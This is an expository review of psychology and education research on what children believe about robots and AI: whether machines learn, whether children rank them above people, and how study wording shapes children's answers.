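# What children believe about robots that learn, become smarter than people and turn dangerous

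## The three-step argument and how researchers ask children about it

Researchers in developmental psychology, education and the study of how children use computers ask what children think robots, computers and AI systems can do, whether children consider them clever or alive, and what children expect of them in the future. Children also ask about these machines on their own. Liam, a seven-year-old from New Lambton in Australia, sent the question "Are robots smarter than humans?" to Curious Kids, a series of experts' answers to children's questions on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. An expert told him that some people expect robots to overtake humans by 2045, others expect it to take hundreds of years, and some worry about making very smart robots.

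Liam's question sits in the middle of an argument that many children hold in some version:

1. Robots can learn.
2. Learning will make robots smarter than people.
3. Robots that are smarter than people will be dangerous.

Each step in the argument needs support that the step before it does not provide. A machine might learn but stop improving well short of human ability, or learn only one thing. Another might outdo people at everything and do them no harm. A machine can also be dangerous without being clever, as a heavy robot arm is if it swings round when a child is in the way.

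A child can hold any one of the claims without the others, and some do. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Mertala and Fagerlund, 2023) quotes a pupil who wrote that AI is knowledge pre-installed in robots and "not learnt knowledge". That pupil rejects the idea that machines learn, but could still believe that they know more than people do. Another pupil in the same survey wrote that one day AI "will destroy the world", a prediction that doesn't require AI to learn or be smarter than people. Timing also matters, because Liam asked about robots now and the argument is mostly about robots in the future. A child can consistently think that people are smarter today and that robots will be smarter by the time she grows up.

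A few terms recur in this research. *Machine learning* means building a program by adjusting it on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. The answer to Liam explains the idea with two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in the 1990s, followed instructions that a team of scientists had given it. AlphaGo Zero became a champion at the board game Go in 2017 after playing five million games against itself over a few days. To say that AlphaGo Zero "learned" is to say that its play improved through those games. Whether anything in it resembled what Liam does at school is a separate matter. (The article calls both programs robots, although neither has a body. Children are no stricter with the word.)

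*Anthropomorphism* is giving human feelings, thoughts or motives to something that is not human, as when a child says that a toy is sad because it lost. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. Psychologists often test it with a story in which a boy leaves his chocolate in a drawer and his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out. They then ask the child where the boy will look for it. Most children over four say he will look in the drawer.

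A *preconception* is an idea that a pupil holds about a subject before being taught it, and a *misconception* is a preconception that researchers judge to be wrong by some stated standard. Mertala and Fagerlund took their standard from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1990 defined AI as the craft of building machines to do things that people need intelligence to do. They took this to mean that AI is not itself intelligent, so they counted a pupil's statement that "robots can think" as a misconception. Someone with a different view of thinking might not have done so. They also treat correctness as a matter of degree and distinguish how wrong an idea is from how firmly the child holds it.

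### From clouds and rivers to computers

The research goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who interviewed children in the 1920s about the sun, the wind, dreams and names. *The Child's Conception of the World* (Piaget, 1929) describes four stages in what children count as alive. They first include anything active, then only things that move, then only things that move by themselves, and finally only animals and plants. Their ideas about consciousness developed similarly. A boy of eight said that the moon knows its own name "because it's alive, it moves", and that matches do not know theirs because they are not alive.

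Researchers have disagreed ever since about how seriously to take such answers. *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects*, a later reply to Piaget, argues that a child who gives feelings to objects may be showing a talent for fantasy rather than a belief. It cites evidence that much younger children distinguish sensibly between animate and inanimate things. Three-year-olds accepted "the lady is sorry" as sensible and rejected "the door is sorry", and four-year-olds tended to say that worms have hearts but twigs do not. A child who says that a robot is angry may likewise be fantasizing rather than stating a belief.

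Computers then disrupted the connection children made between life and movement. The sociologist Sherry Turkle studied children with the first electronic toys in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and described them in *The Second Self* (1984). She later restated the finding in *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*. Children who took apart a wind-up car could find the springs that drove it, but when they opened a computer toy they found a chip, a battery and some wires. With no mechanism to follow, they explained the toy by what it knew, wanted or felt. These toys mostly sat still, but they talked, spelled and won games, and when children debated whether one was alive, they argued about its mind. Turkle reports that by the 1990s children had learned to say computers were "just machines" but still credited them with intentions and ideas. Her observations and long interviews show children's reasoning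 in detail but provide little evidence of how many children reason in each way.

In a 1995 study described in *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life* (Bernstein, 2006), the psychologists Scaife and van Duuren measured how many children think computers have brains. They showed participants, from five-year-olds to adults, a person, a robot, a computer, a doll and a book, and asked whether each had a brain, or "a sort of brain" different from ours. About half of the five-year-olds said the robot had a brain, but only 20% said the computer did. By seven, children attributed brains to both nearly as often as adults did. From that age they also tended to group the person, the robot and the computer together, apart from the doll and the book, which suggests that they were judging by what the things could do with information.

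The five-year-olds answered differently about robots than about computers, which matters because later studies ask variously about "robots", "computers" and "AI" as if the words were interchangeable. The phrase "a sort of brain" is also a problem, because children could agree with it whether they thought a computer had something faintly brain-like or pictured an actual brain.

In a 1996 follow-up, researchers asked children what robots and computers could do on their own. Most seven- and eleven-year-olds thought robots could carry out movements independently, but fewer than half of the children thought robots or computers had any of the other abilities on the list. This doesn't necessarily mean they thought machines were unintelligent. Bernstein points out that the list included coughing, dreaming and feeling sad, and a child can think a computer is very clever without believing it can cough.

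Researchers still ask children the kind of question Turkle asked. *It's like a giant brain with a keyboard* repeated a study from 30 years earlier with children aged five to eight. The children were willing to consider whether computers can think, but they lacked factual knowledge of how computers work, even though they used them regularly.

### Ways of asking

Very young children cannot fill in a written survey, so researchers often offer them two opinions and ask which they share. In the questionnaire for PopBots, a robot kit for young children, two cartoon characters disagree about whether robots are smarter than they are, and the child sides with one or places herself in between. Since each opinion belongs to a character, neither looks like the answer the adult wants. But the child may have had no opinion on the matter before hearing the characters, and a roughly even split in a class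 could mean either that the children were guessing or that they really disagreed. Asking for reasons helps to distinguish the two. Bernstein used a forced-choice task to find out which of eight things children considered alive and intelligent, then had them justify their answers about what was alive and what could think.

Unlike a choice between two characters, a rating scale measures how strongly a child agrees, but its middle option is hard to interpret. Mertala and Fagerlund asked 195 pupils to rate the statement "I know this subject well" from 1 to 5, and 39% chose 3. Some probably meant they knew a moderate amount. Others may have meant "I don't know" or "no opinion", and earlier research suggests that children have difficulty with middle options. A researcher who averages the answers treats both groups as moderately knowledgeable.

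Open questions are the best way to find ideas that no adult thought to put on a list, because the child has to supply the content. They also produce many missing and unclear answers. In the Finnish survey, 32 pupils wrote "I don't know" or something like it both when asked what AI means and when asked how it works. One pupil wrote only that "it works with reason". The researchers could make sense of this because the same pupil had elsewhere called AI robots a form of life, but they couldn't ask follow-up questions in a written survey.

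Drawings can show whether a child understands how a mechanism works. Piaget found that boys of about eight could draw a complete diagram of how a bicycle works, and he took the agreement between them as a sign that they had thought about it before he asked. Drawings of AI are harder to interpret because a program has no visible parts. A child who draws a metal man with square eyes may believe that AI looks like that, may have seen one in a film, or may just know how to draw one.

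The later steps of the argument concern machines that do not exist yet, and researchers can ask about them through fictional scenarios. But a child may not accept the premise. Piaget asked a boy of nine and a half to suppose that everyone had always called the sun "moon" and the moon "sun", and then asked whether anyone would have known that this was wrong. The boy, still answering about the world he knew, said yes, because the sun is always bigger. A child told to imagine a robot cleverer than any person may likewise answer about a toy she has at home. Even a child who accepts the story shows only what she thinks would follow from it, not whether she expects it to happen.

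Children say more in group interviews, and they say it to each other, which makes these interviews useful for hearing arguments but bad for counting opinions. Turkle describes children arguing about Merlin, a toy that played noughts and crosses almost perfectly but was programmed to make occasional mistakes. Robert, aged seven, saw a friend beat it, tried the same trick, and got a draw. He called Merlin a cheater and threw it into the sand. Two other boys told him that Merlin could not know whether it cheated, and one added that when it cheats "it doesn't even know it's cheating". Jenny, who was six, objected that "to cheat you have to know you are cheating". The children were applying theory of mind to a toy, and no questionnaire would have produced this exchange. But if someone had polled the four of them afterwards, the discussion would have influenced their answers.

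### How wording leads the answer

A Finnish project on teaching machine learning shows how a question can suggest ideas to children. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *ML education for K-12* (2021), Henriikka Vartiainen and colleagues studied 34 sixth-graders through group discussions, interviews, and tests before and after the lessons. To find out what the pupils already thought about artificial intelligence, the researchers first asked them to draw or write down ideas about "how one could teach a computer", which implies that a computer can be taught.

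Children who read that instruction learn from it that computers can be taught and that people teach them. Mertala and Fagerlund call this *conceptual priming* and argue that it probably makes the answers more alike than an open question would. The prompt is a good way to find out how pupils imagine the teaching would go, but it cannot show how many of them already believed that a machine can learn, which is the first step of the argument.

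In their own survey, the researchers asked pupils to describe what they thought artificial intelligence "means", and the answers varied far more. Some pupils did not connect the term with technology, and described people making quick decisions or thinking before they act. The open question still contained a hint, because the Finnish word for AI is *tekoäly*, and *teko* can mean "artificial" but also "an act". Pupils who had never heard the term may have worked out a meaning from its parts.

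Piaget had met the same difficulty with questions about the sun. Asking a child "What makes the sun move?" suggests that something outside the sun moves it. The child then invents a wind or a god, though she may always have supposed that the sun moves by itself. He thought long lists also influence answers, because a child who has said that a fish and a bird are alive tends to keep saying yes when the list reaches the clouds. (Scaife and van Duuren's five-year-olds at least did not say yes to everything, since they treated the robot and the computer so differently.) A questionnaire that asked whether robots can learn, then whether they will become smarter than people, then whether they might hurt someone would give a child every step of the argument, so three yeses would be weak evidence that she had put the steps together herself.

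Piaget's remedy was a flexible interview, which he called the clinical method after the way psychiatrists examine patients. The Centre Jean Piaget describes the French original of the book, *La représentation du monde chez l'enfant*, as the first work to present the method in detail. The interviewer asks the same question in several forms, looks for links with the child's other beliefs, and after a while suggests the opposite of the child's answer. Children usually then drop an answer they took from the interviewer, but they keep one they invented for fun and may defend it even harder. Piaget therefore compared many children of different ages to see whether an answer was common and whether it faded gradually as they grew older. The method takes time and training, and a written survey can't reproduce it.

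He also told researchers to take their questions from ones that children ask unprompted, since the form of a question shows what the child already assumes. A child who asks "Who made the sun?" assumes that someone did. By this reasoning, Liam's question shows that he assumes robots and people can be ranked on a single scale of smartness. There is nothing in it about learning or danger.

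## What children mean by "smart", and whether they rate machines above people

Different children call a machine smart for different reasons, such as its speed, how many facts it can produce, its lack of mistakes, or what it can see and smell. A machine can have some of these qualities without the others. A pocket calculator is fast and gets its sums right, but it can't answer a question about animals.

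It also matters whom the child compares the machine with. A six-year-old who says "It's smarter than me" could mean that the machine contains more facts than she knows, as any encyclopedia does, or that it is cleverer than she is but perhaps not as clever as her older sister. Neither means that it is smarter than people in general, including scientists, which is the claim that the argument about dangerous robots depends on. Most researchers have asked children narrower questions.

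### A mouse, a robot and a maze

In *How smart are the smart toys?* (2018), Druga, Williams and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied what people count as smart by showing them the same task done in different ways. They recruited 30 children aged four to ten and 23 of their parents from the Boston area, and questioned the children and parents separately.

Each participant watched three videos of a mouse and three of Cozmo, a small toy robot with a camera and a face made of lights. In every video, the mouse or robot searched a maze for cheese. In the "strategic" version, it explored each option systematically and never went back over the same ground. In the "random" version, it turned arbitrarily, often taking the same path several times before it reached the cheese. In the "lucky" version, it went straight to the cheese on the first try. After each video, participants rated how smart the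 mouse or robot was from 1 to 5. They then explained how each had solved the maze and said which of the two was smarter.

Someone who judges only by results should rate the lucky run highest, and someone who judges by method should rate the strategic run above the random one. Participants judged the mouse by results. They rated the lucky mouse highest, and they rated the strategic mouse about the same as the random one because they marked it down for taking so long. They also rated the robot's strategic and random runs about equally, but they rated its lucky run below both because they believed that a robot that made no wrong turns must have had the answers ahead of time.

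A perfect run therefore counted in the mouse's favour but against the robot. Presumably nobody suspected the mouse because a map can't be loaded into an animal. Druga and colleagues report these ratings for children and parents together, so it's unclear whether the four-year-olds shared the suspicion or it came mostly from older children and adults.

The researchers designed the videos to make the robot and the mouse equal, but most children and most parents said the robot was smarter. Participants probably held this opinion before watching. One seven-year-old said, "I mean, robots are already smart". Expectations may also have affected what people noticed. Children tended to say that the robot was faster and that the mouse backtracked a lot, while parents who mentioned performance said the mouse was quick.

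The researchers sorted participants' descriptions of the robot into six kinds, and many people used more than one:

| What the description mentioned | Children 4–7 | Children 8–10 | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses, such as seeing the cheese | 58% | 45% | 52% |
| Strategy | 26% | 91% | 30% |
| Performance, such as speed | 32% | 36% | 9% |
| Mental abilities, such as memory | 37% | 0% | 35% |
| What it is, or who controls it | 16% | 27% | 39% |
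| Feelings and wants | 5% | 0% | 0% |

About half of each group mentioned the senses, and some children based their answer on them. An eight-year-old asked whether the robot could smell the cheese. When the researchers said they didn't know, he concluded that the mouse was smarter "because he has a nose to smell cheese". Another child preferred the robot because it "could see things in a way that the mouse couldn't". Speed mattered too. A four-year-old reasoned that the mouse was smart because it was fast, and fast because it was hungry, then said that the robot was also very fast because it was very hungry. The older children talked about strategy far more than the others did, but there were only about ten of them, so the 91% figure is unreliable.

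Two children who knew that people had programmed the robot drew opposite conclusions about how smart it was. A nine-year-old chose the mouse because it was an animal, whereas the robot "is programmed by humans". An eight-year-old thought that the robot could get through the maze more easily because humans had programmed it. Their mothers also disagreed. One said that the robot was not smart because it was not alive, and the other thought that the human controlling it might be smarter than the mouse. Druga and colleagues suspected that participants would have found the question less confusing if they could have tried the robot in new mazes and seen whether its program let it adapt.

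Participants also steered Cozmo through a Lego maze using only the view from its camera. About half said that both the mouse and the robot were smarter than they were, and nobody said that only the mouse was. Parents answered much as children did. They probably meant smarter at mazes, since it is unlikely that about half the parents thought a mouse was smarter than they were in general.

The question itself probably explains this result. Druga and colleagues describe it once as whether the mouse or robot was better at solving the maze, and once as whether it was smarter than the participant. People who had just got lost in a Lego maze could reasonably answer that a mouse would have done better. A ten-year-old complained that it was harder for her "as I couldn't see everything". The answers are therefore weak evidence that children generally rank robots above themselves. Some children did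 consider intelligence more broadly, and said that neither the mouse nor the robot could be smarter than they were because a robot lacks human ingenuity.

Children's ideas about smartness may come partly from their parents. In 21 of the 30 pairs, parent and child picked the same one as smarter, and ten pairs explained their views in very similar language. But most children and most parents picked the robot, so many pairs would have agreed by chance. If two thirds of each group had chosen it independently, about 17 pairs would have matched.

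The ratings of the six videos are better evidence. Children aged eight to ten agreed more closely with their own parents than younger children did, and more closely than pairs of people from different families agreed with each other. Druga and colleagues conclude that parents heavily influence children's judgements of machine intelligence by the age of eight. That is plausible, but the unrelated pairs included children as well as adults, so older children may have begun to answer like adults in general, with their own parents influencing them no more than anyone else's.

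### Children who know robots better

Children may also get the idea that robots are smart from experience. Bernstein looked for effects of experience in a study of 60 children aged four to seven at the Children's Museum of Pittsburgh. She and her adviser, Kevin Crowley, published it as a journal article in 2008. The children saw pictures of a person, a cat, a plant, a doll, a computer, a calculator, a humanoid robot and a wheeled rover. Bernstein asked which of them could think, remember, plan, learn and add numbers, and the children answered by placing pennies on the pictures.

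On average, the children credited the person with 4.9 of the five abilities, the cat with 3.3, the humanoid robot with 3.0 and the rover with 2.7. The computer got only 1.8, barely more than the calculator's 1.7, which might surprise adults. Bernstein points out that the children rated the things they thought could move by themselves as the most intelligent.

Adding numbers was the only ability that more children attributed to a machine than to the person (93% for the calculator, 90% for the person). No more than about a quarter said the calculator had any of the other abilities. Most of these children did not infer that something good at sums must be clever in other ways. A child who thinks robots will become smarter than people has to make a much bigger inference of this kind.

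Bernstein gave each child a point for every robot toy, book, video, museum visit or similar opportunity that parents reported in a survey. Children with three or more points attributed an average of 3.5 intelligent abilities to the humanoid robot, compared with 2.5 for the rest. The first group did not attribute more biological characteristics to it, such as growing or needing food, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. Both groups gave the cat about 3.3, so children with less experience put the robot below the cat, while those with more put it at about the same level.

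Children with more experience of robots had a higher opinion of them. But Bernstein did not control which children had that experience, and children who already admire robots may be the ones whose parents buy robot toys. The more experienced group was also mostly boys (21 of 26), while the other group was mostly girls (24 of 34). Once Bernstein took into account whether children thought the humanoid robot was alive, the difference in opinion between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

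When she asked the children how they knew that something could think, their most common answer for the person and the cat was that it had a brain. Only 6 of the 33 children who explained why the humanoid robot could think gave that reason. Four said that people had built it that way, and four said that a person controlled it. As in the maze study, some children treated human control as a sign of a machine's intelligence, although a robot that someone controls might seem not to need to think.

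### "Is it smarter than you?"

Bernstein's pennies show which abilities children think a robot has, but not whether they rank it above themselves. Druga, Breazeal and colleagues asked about that more directly in *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (2017). They let 26 children aged three to ten play with four devices: two voice assistants built into speakers (Amazon's Alexa and Google Home), the Cozmo robot, and Julie, a chatbot on a tablet. After each 15-minute session, the children answered questions by placing a sticker between two monsters who disagreed, much as in the PopBots questionnaire.

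Among the six- to ten-year-olds, every child who answered about Alexa said it was smarter than they were. For Google Home, 43% said so and the rest put their stickers in the middle. Only 20% thought Cozmo was smarter than they were, while 40% said it was not as smart. The three- and four-year-olds did not rank the devices in the same order. Among them, 20% said Alexa was smarter than they were, none said so about Google Home, and 40% said so about Cozmo. There were only four or five children at each station, so 20% may well be a single child.

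Later summaries tend to omit these differences. According to the introduction to the maze study, children aged six to ten considered the assistants and smart toys more intelligent than themselves, but the figures clearly support this only for Alexa. If the pattern is real, older children were much more impressed by devices that could look things up than by a robot that could roll around and pull faces. Bernstein's younger children did roughly the opposite, ranking the moving robots above the computer. Druga and Williams report in *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys* that older children said they considered the devices more intelligent because the devices had access to more information.

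Some of the children tested the devices by asking about subjects they already knew. Seven-year-old Violet, who knew a lot about sloths, asked each device about them. Google Home answered and Alexa did not, so she thought Google Home was "a little bit smarter because he knows a little more". Mia, who was nine and a half, decided from her own questions that Google Home was probably as smart as she was. This is a sensible way to find gaps in what a device can answer, but a child can only use it to check answers she already knows.

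The MIT Media Lab's *Generation AI* describes a girl in the same study who asked Alexa what sloths eat. When it could not help, she walked over to a second Alexa speaker to see whether "the other Alexa" knew. The writer worries that children give technology too much authority without understanding how it works. The girl did misunderstand the speakers, since she seems to have thought that each had its own knowledge, as two people would. But she did not treat the first speaker as an authority, because she accepted that a device might not have the answer and looked for another source.

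### Whom children ask for facts

In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children’s Trust in Technology* (2026), psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman describe findings from their research with thousands of young children. They write that by the age of seven, children often prefer technological sources to friends, teachers or other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. Children who prefer to ask a machine presumably expect a better answer from it than from a person.

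The younger children in this research were less selective about what they trusted a voice assistant to answer. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) had 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight listen to an unfamiliar voice assistant and a person answering questions. With age, children increasingly trusted the assistant for facts and the person for personal information about the experimenter. An earlier conference summary, Girouard and Danovitch's *Is the Device Always Right?* (2021), adds that the younger children trusted the assistant even for personal information about the researcher, and thought of it as more human-like. (Girouard formerly published as Girouard-Hallam.) The older children understood that an assistant might be able to answer questions about science but have no information about the researcher.

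For *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) asked 164 children aged seven to ten to judge how well Google and a person could answer questions about the past, present and future. The children thought questions about the future were the hardest to answer, but they expected Google to answer them better than a person would, even though a search engine cannot look up what has not happened yet. They may have been thinking of weather forecasts, which are online. They may also believe that Google can work out answers as well as look them up.

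Children have also begun to consult machines about people. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues, who gave children aged six and eight 21 questions. For each question, the children chose between asking their parent, who was on the phone from a nearby room, and asking the voice version of ChatGPT on a tablet. When the question was about understanding another person, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing, the children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent. This need not contradict the earlier findings on personal information, because those concerned the experimenter's private life and the meaning of a stare is a more general matter. The children may also have chosen ChatGPT because talking to it was more fun.

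Not every study has found a preference for machines. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa’s Answers* (2019) reports on Chinese children aged five to eight who heard a voice assistant and their teacher disagree. For instance, the assistant said Mars takes 600 days to go round the sun, and the teacher said 700. The children overwhelmingly believed the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. American children of the same age were sceptical too. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don’t trust Alexa*, Silvia Lovato of Northwestern University found that these children tested assistants with questions about unicorns and other fantasy creatures. The assistants often replied that they did not know, which made them seem less trustworthy.

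The difference may be due more to whom the children were comparing with the devices than to improvements in the devices since 2019. The Chinese children had to decide whether their own teacher was wrong, and Matthew Johnson of the organisation Media Smarts points out that children have learned to trust their teachers. Preferring Google to an unspecified person is much easier, and a child who does so could still trust her teacher over Google.

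### Does AI know everything?

Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Almighty ChatGPT?*, investigated whether children believe that generative AI, meaning AI such as chatbots that produces text, images or sound, knows everything. They surveyed 870 German pupils in grades six to eight in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was still new. Teachers had nominated all of the pupils for a programme for children talented in mathematics and science. Because 512 of them took part in both years, the researchers could see whether individual pupils changed their minds.

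By the researchers' measure, 20% of the pupils in 2023 believed that generative AI was all-knowing, and 16% did in 2024. Universität Tübingen's *Fehlvorstellungen über KI drohen Bildungsunterschiede zu verschärfen* (2026), a press release on the study, gives the answers to three separate statements:

| Statement | Agreed in 2023 | Agreed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI knows everything | 13% | 10% |
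| AI makes no mistakes | 10% | 6% |
| AI knows more than my teachers | 39% | 34% |

The belief was less common in 2024 than in 2023 because the group of pupils surveyed had changed. On average, pupils who answered in both years did not change their view, so the fall is not evidence that pupils learned from experience. Most of those who held the belief in 2023 still held it a year later, although Jansen notes that they had come across AI's mistakes in the media, in lessons and in their own use.

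Pupils who did better on cognitive tests, and those who enjoyed demanding thinking, were less likely to believe in an all-knowing AI at the start and more likely to give up the belief. The percentages are therefore a limited guide to other children. A survey of ordinary classes would probably find the belief more often than a survey of gifted ones.

In 2023, three times as many pupils agreed that AI knows more than their teachers as agreed that it knows everything, so most of those who agreed with the first statement must have thought there were things AI didn't know. Ulrich Trautwein, one of the researchers, says that AI's rapid progress makes it less and less clear that the statement about teachers is a misconception. But none of the three statements is about intelligence. A pupil could agree that AI knows more than her teacher and still think her teacher was more intelligent, just as she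 could accept that a dictionary contains more words than her teacher can remember.

### Above children but below scientists

Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, asked children about both knowledge and smartness. In 2022 they collected questionnaires from 166 children aged eight to eleven at two Scottish schools, and held group interviews with 28 children, the youngest aged six. The schools were in fairly well-off areas, and 92% of the children who filled in the questionnaire had a smart speaker at home, usually an Alexa.

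When children were asked whether Alexa was smart, 79% said yes. Only 35% said that it always gives correct information, and another 44% said "maybe". The eleven-year-olds were more likely than the younger children to call it smart, even though they realised that it was sometimes wrong. These children plainly thought that a machine could be smart and still make mistakes. When Andries and Robertson asked whether a smart speaker could think for itself, 29% said yes, 39% said "maybe" and 32% said no. If the same children answered both questions, at least one in ten called Alexa smart but said that it could not think for itself.

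The children interviewed often took "smart" to mean having quick access to many facts. They also mentioned difficult sums, playing music and writing rap lyrics. One boy had asked Alexa how many people play the video game Fortnite. It answered in about a second, and he thought scientists would need ten minutes. A girl in his group replied that scientists might need two years to do a survey. She had noticed that somebody has to count the players before Alexa can report the number, which his comparison left out.

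Andries and Robertson found that the children generally ranked smart speakers above children but below scientists. Some made exceptions for an older brother or sister, or for themselves. One boy told another child that Alexa was "definitely smarter than you. Maybe not me". A child can therefore sincerely say that Alexa is smarter than herself without believing that it is smarter than people in general.

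Some older children credited the people behind the machine. One boy said that Alexa was not smart but that its designers and coders were, and that they had used their smartness to program it. Andries and Robertson also describe a German study, published in 2020, in which Festerling and Siraj talked with 27 children aged six to ten about voice assistants. Those children saw humans as the creators of machines and thought that built-in limits keep machines from surpassing human intelligence. This is closer than anything in the Scottish questionnaire to an answer on whether children rate machines above people in general, though it comes from a few children discussing devices older than ChatGPT.

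A child might understandably rank a machine below its makers if everything it knows came from them. But some of the Scottish children couldn't explain all of a machine's knowledge that way. One group wondered whether somebody had programmed in an answer for every possible question. A girl of about ten objected that, to answer questions about the weather, the programmers "would have needed to know the future". She also asked how Alexa could know so much if it was only six years old.

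## Whether robots can learn, and whether learning makes them smarter

A machine could answer questions that its programmers can't if it had learned the answers itself. Many children, including some who have not yet started school, accept that robots can learn, but this is only the first step of the argument.

### Teaching a robot about food

The fullest evidence on young children comes from *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019). In spring 2018, the researchers took the PopBots robot kit into five Boston-area classrooms, where 80 children aged four to six trained robots in three activities. Before and after, the children answered the same questions about robots, presented through disagreeing cartoon characters. About a third of the children were in pre-kindergarten (mostly ages four and five) and the rest were in kindergarten (mostly ages five and six).

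Each robot had a smartphone for a face and a Lego body that the children built. They trained it by moving pictures around on a tablet, so they did not need to read. First they entered the rules of rock-paper-scissors and played against the robot, which used their last three moves to predict the next one. Then they taught it to sort healthy food from unhealthy food. Finally they chose how fast happy or sad music should be and whether the tune should rise or fall, and the robot remixed melodies they played to it. Each activity took 10 to 15 minutes.

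Food sorting is the plainest example of machine learning among these, and Williams, Park and colleagues (2019) explain how it works in *PopBots*. The robot starts with the colour and food group of 20 foods, and their calories and sugar per 100 grams. A child teaches it which foods are healthy by dragging some of them under a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. When she taps an unsorted food, the program finds the sorted foods most like it. It copies the label of the closest one if she has sorted three or fewer, and otherwise uses the labels of the three closest. The robot then explains its guess aloud, for instance that bananas are a lot like corn and corn is healthy, so bananas are probably healthy too.

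Suppose a child teaches a robot that ice cream is healthy and bananas are unhealthy, then asks it about corn. Corn is more like a banana than like ice cream, so the robot calls corn unhealthy. Its comparison is correct, but its answer is wrong because the child gave it the wrong labels. On a test question about this case, 85.5% of the children predicted the robot's mistake. Another question described a robot that had seen only strawberries and tomatoes, both labelled good. It would put chocolate in the good group too, because it had no example of a bad food.

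So these children saw a kind of learning that makes a machine better at one task but leaves it dependent on its teacher. An observant child might also have noticed that nobody in the classroom had told the robot how much sugar corn contains. The researchers had loaded that information in advance. Children would have been partly right to say that the robot had learned about food, or that its knowledge was built in.

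Rock-paper-scissors gave a stronger impression of progress. During the game, the robot told the children, "The more you play me, the better we will get." A child who later agreed that robots can learn may have been repeating what the robot said.

### What changed after the lessons

The questionnaire had five pairs of opposing statements. They covered whether robots can learn, are smarter than the child answering, always follow rules, are more like toys or people, and are more like children or adults.

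Before the lessons, 66% of the children said that robots can learn new things. They had already had a hint, because the researcher's script for the first session introduced the robot, before the questions, as one they could "build and teach to make it smarter". Still, that is a large majority for children this young, most of whom had never used a robotics kit.

After the lessons the figure was 75%, a gain of about seven children if all 80 answered both times. The rise might be chance, because Williams and colleagues tested all five questions for change and found a significant shift on only two, neither of which was the learning question. Williams (2018), in *PopBots*, the master's thesis from the same project, says that after the curriculum the children "developed an understanding of robots as 'learning' machines", but most of them seem to have had that understanding before the lessons.

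When first asked whether robots were smarter than they were, 62% of the children chose the middle option. Afterwards fewer did, and the two year groups' answers had diverged. More than half of the pre-kindergarten children now said robots were smarter, compared with 16% of the kindergarten children. Most of the younger group also said robots were like toys (80%, against 15% of the older group), so some of them apparently thought a toy could be smarter than they were.

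These figures allow a rough check on whether the children who believed that robots can learn also believed that robots are smarter. The sample had 27 children in pre-kindergarten and 53 in kindergarten. Three quarters of the sample said that robots can learn, but fewer than half would have called robots smarter even if every pre-kindergarten child had done so. Many children must therefore have thought that robots can learn without thinking that robots were already smarter than them. They may still have expected robots to become smarter later, but the questionnaire had no question about that.

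### High scorers, low scorers and rules

The researchers also compared the quarter of the children who did best on the test questions with the quarter who did worst, though each group had only about 20 children. According to the paper's abstract, those who did better "saw robots as people who were smarter than them", and those who did worse saw them as toys that were not as smart. The results only partly support this. In the top quarter, 73% said robots were more like people than toys. In the bottom quarter, 53% said robots were more like toys and 58% said robots were not as smart as they were, although the difference on smartness fell just short of statistical significance. The written results give no percentage for the claim that high scorers thought robots were smarter than themselves.

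The abstract also slightly overstates the finding about age. It says that the older children saw robots as less smart than themselves. Only 16% of them called robots smarter, but some of the rest may have chosen the middle answer.

In the slides for their conference talk, Williams and colleagues write that learning about AI caused children to relate to technology "more as an intellectual other", which comes close to saying that children rate robots more highly once they understand them, but the study had no comparison group of children who skipped the lessons. The age difference doesn't fit the idea well either, because the younger children scored lower on the test on average (59% against 71%) but were more likely to call robots smarter. The two papers disagree about whether that gap in scores is significant. The test may also have favoured children who already thought of robots as having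 minds, because it asked what the robot "will think", which other children may have found a silly way to talk about a toy.

The children's views on rules did change significantly. To find out whether children thought a robot could choose to disobey, the researchers included the statement that robots always follow the rules. Only 3% rejected it before the lessons, and many more did afterwards. The researchers credit the music activity, which they designed to show that robots don't always follow the rules and can be creative.

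I would not read this as a belief in disobedient robots, though a later study that quoted the figure alone might.

The remixing program always followed rules. To speed up a tune, for example, it split long notes into several short ones. The children had seen a robot play something they had not played to it, which is very different from seeing a robot refuse an instruction.

Williams and colleagues comment on the first round of answers that the children believed robots "are able to become smarter" but cannot think outside the rules. The claim about becoming smarter is an inference. The children had agreed that robots can learn new things, but nobody asked them whether learning makes a robot smarter. The researchers had asked about learning to find out whether children think a robot's intelligence can grow, so they connected learning with becoming smarter. Some five-year-olds may not have made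 that connection. A child who learns a new song, for example, might not say that she is any smarter.

It is also unclear which robots the children had in mind. After finishing the activities, six-year-old Jane told a researcher that PopBots were just toys and that "the only real robots are in movies". When the researcher said her lab had robots, Jane replied that those weren't real either, because real robots tell you what to do. If Jane said that robots can learn, she could have meant the Lego one she had just trained or the glass one she had seen in a film.

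### Machines that come with their knowledge

Some older children think machines don't learn at all. In Mertala and Fagerlund's Finnish survey, carried out in spring 2021, 12 pupils (6.2%) described AI as a machine with knowledge or intelligence already installed. One wrote that AI is "a human-invented intelligence that is often given to robots". Another called it "made intelligence, not intelligence that has manifested by itself". On this view, a machine can be only as clever as its makers made it and can't become cleverer on its own.

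The Finnish word for computer, *tietokone*, literally means "knowledge machine", which may encourage the idea. One pupil defined AI as a device that "doesn't think but knows things", just as a computer does.

Three times as many pupils (35, or 18%) described AI as human-like. They wrote, for instance, that it could have emotions and a personality, or that it was a species. These pupils might well expect AI to learn as people do, although the survey did not cover this. Mertala and Fagerlund mention a study by Szczuka and colleagues in which some children believed that Alexa is taught much as a person is. Andries and Robertson suspected that some of the Scottish children assumed that machines develop over time as humans do. That would explain why one girl found it strange that a six-year-old Alexa knew so much.

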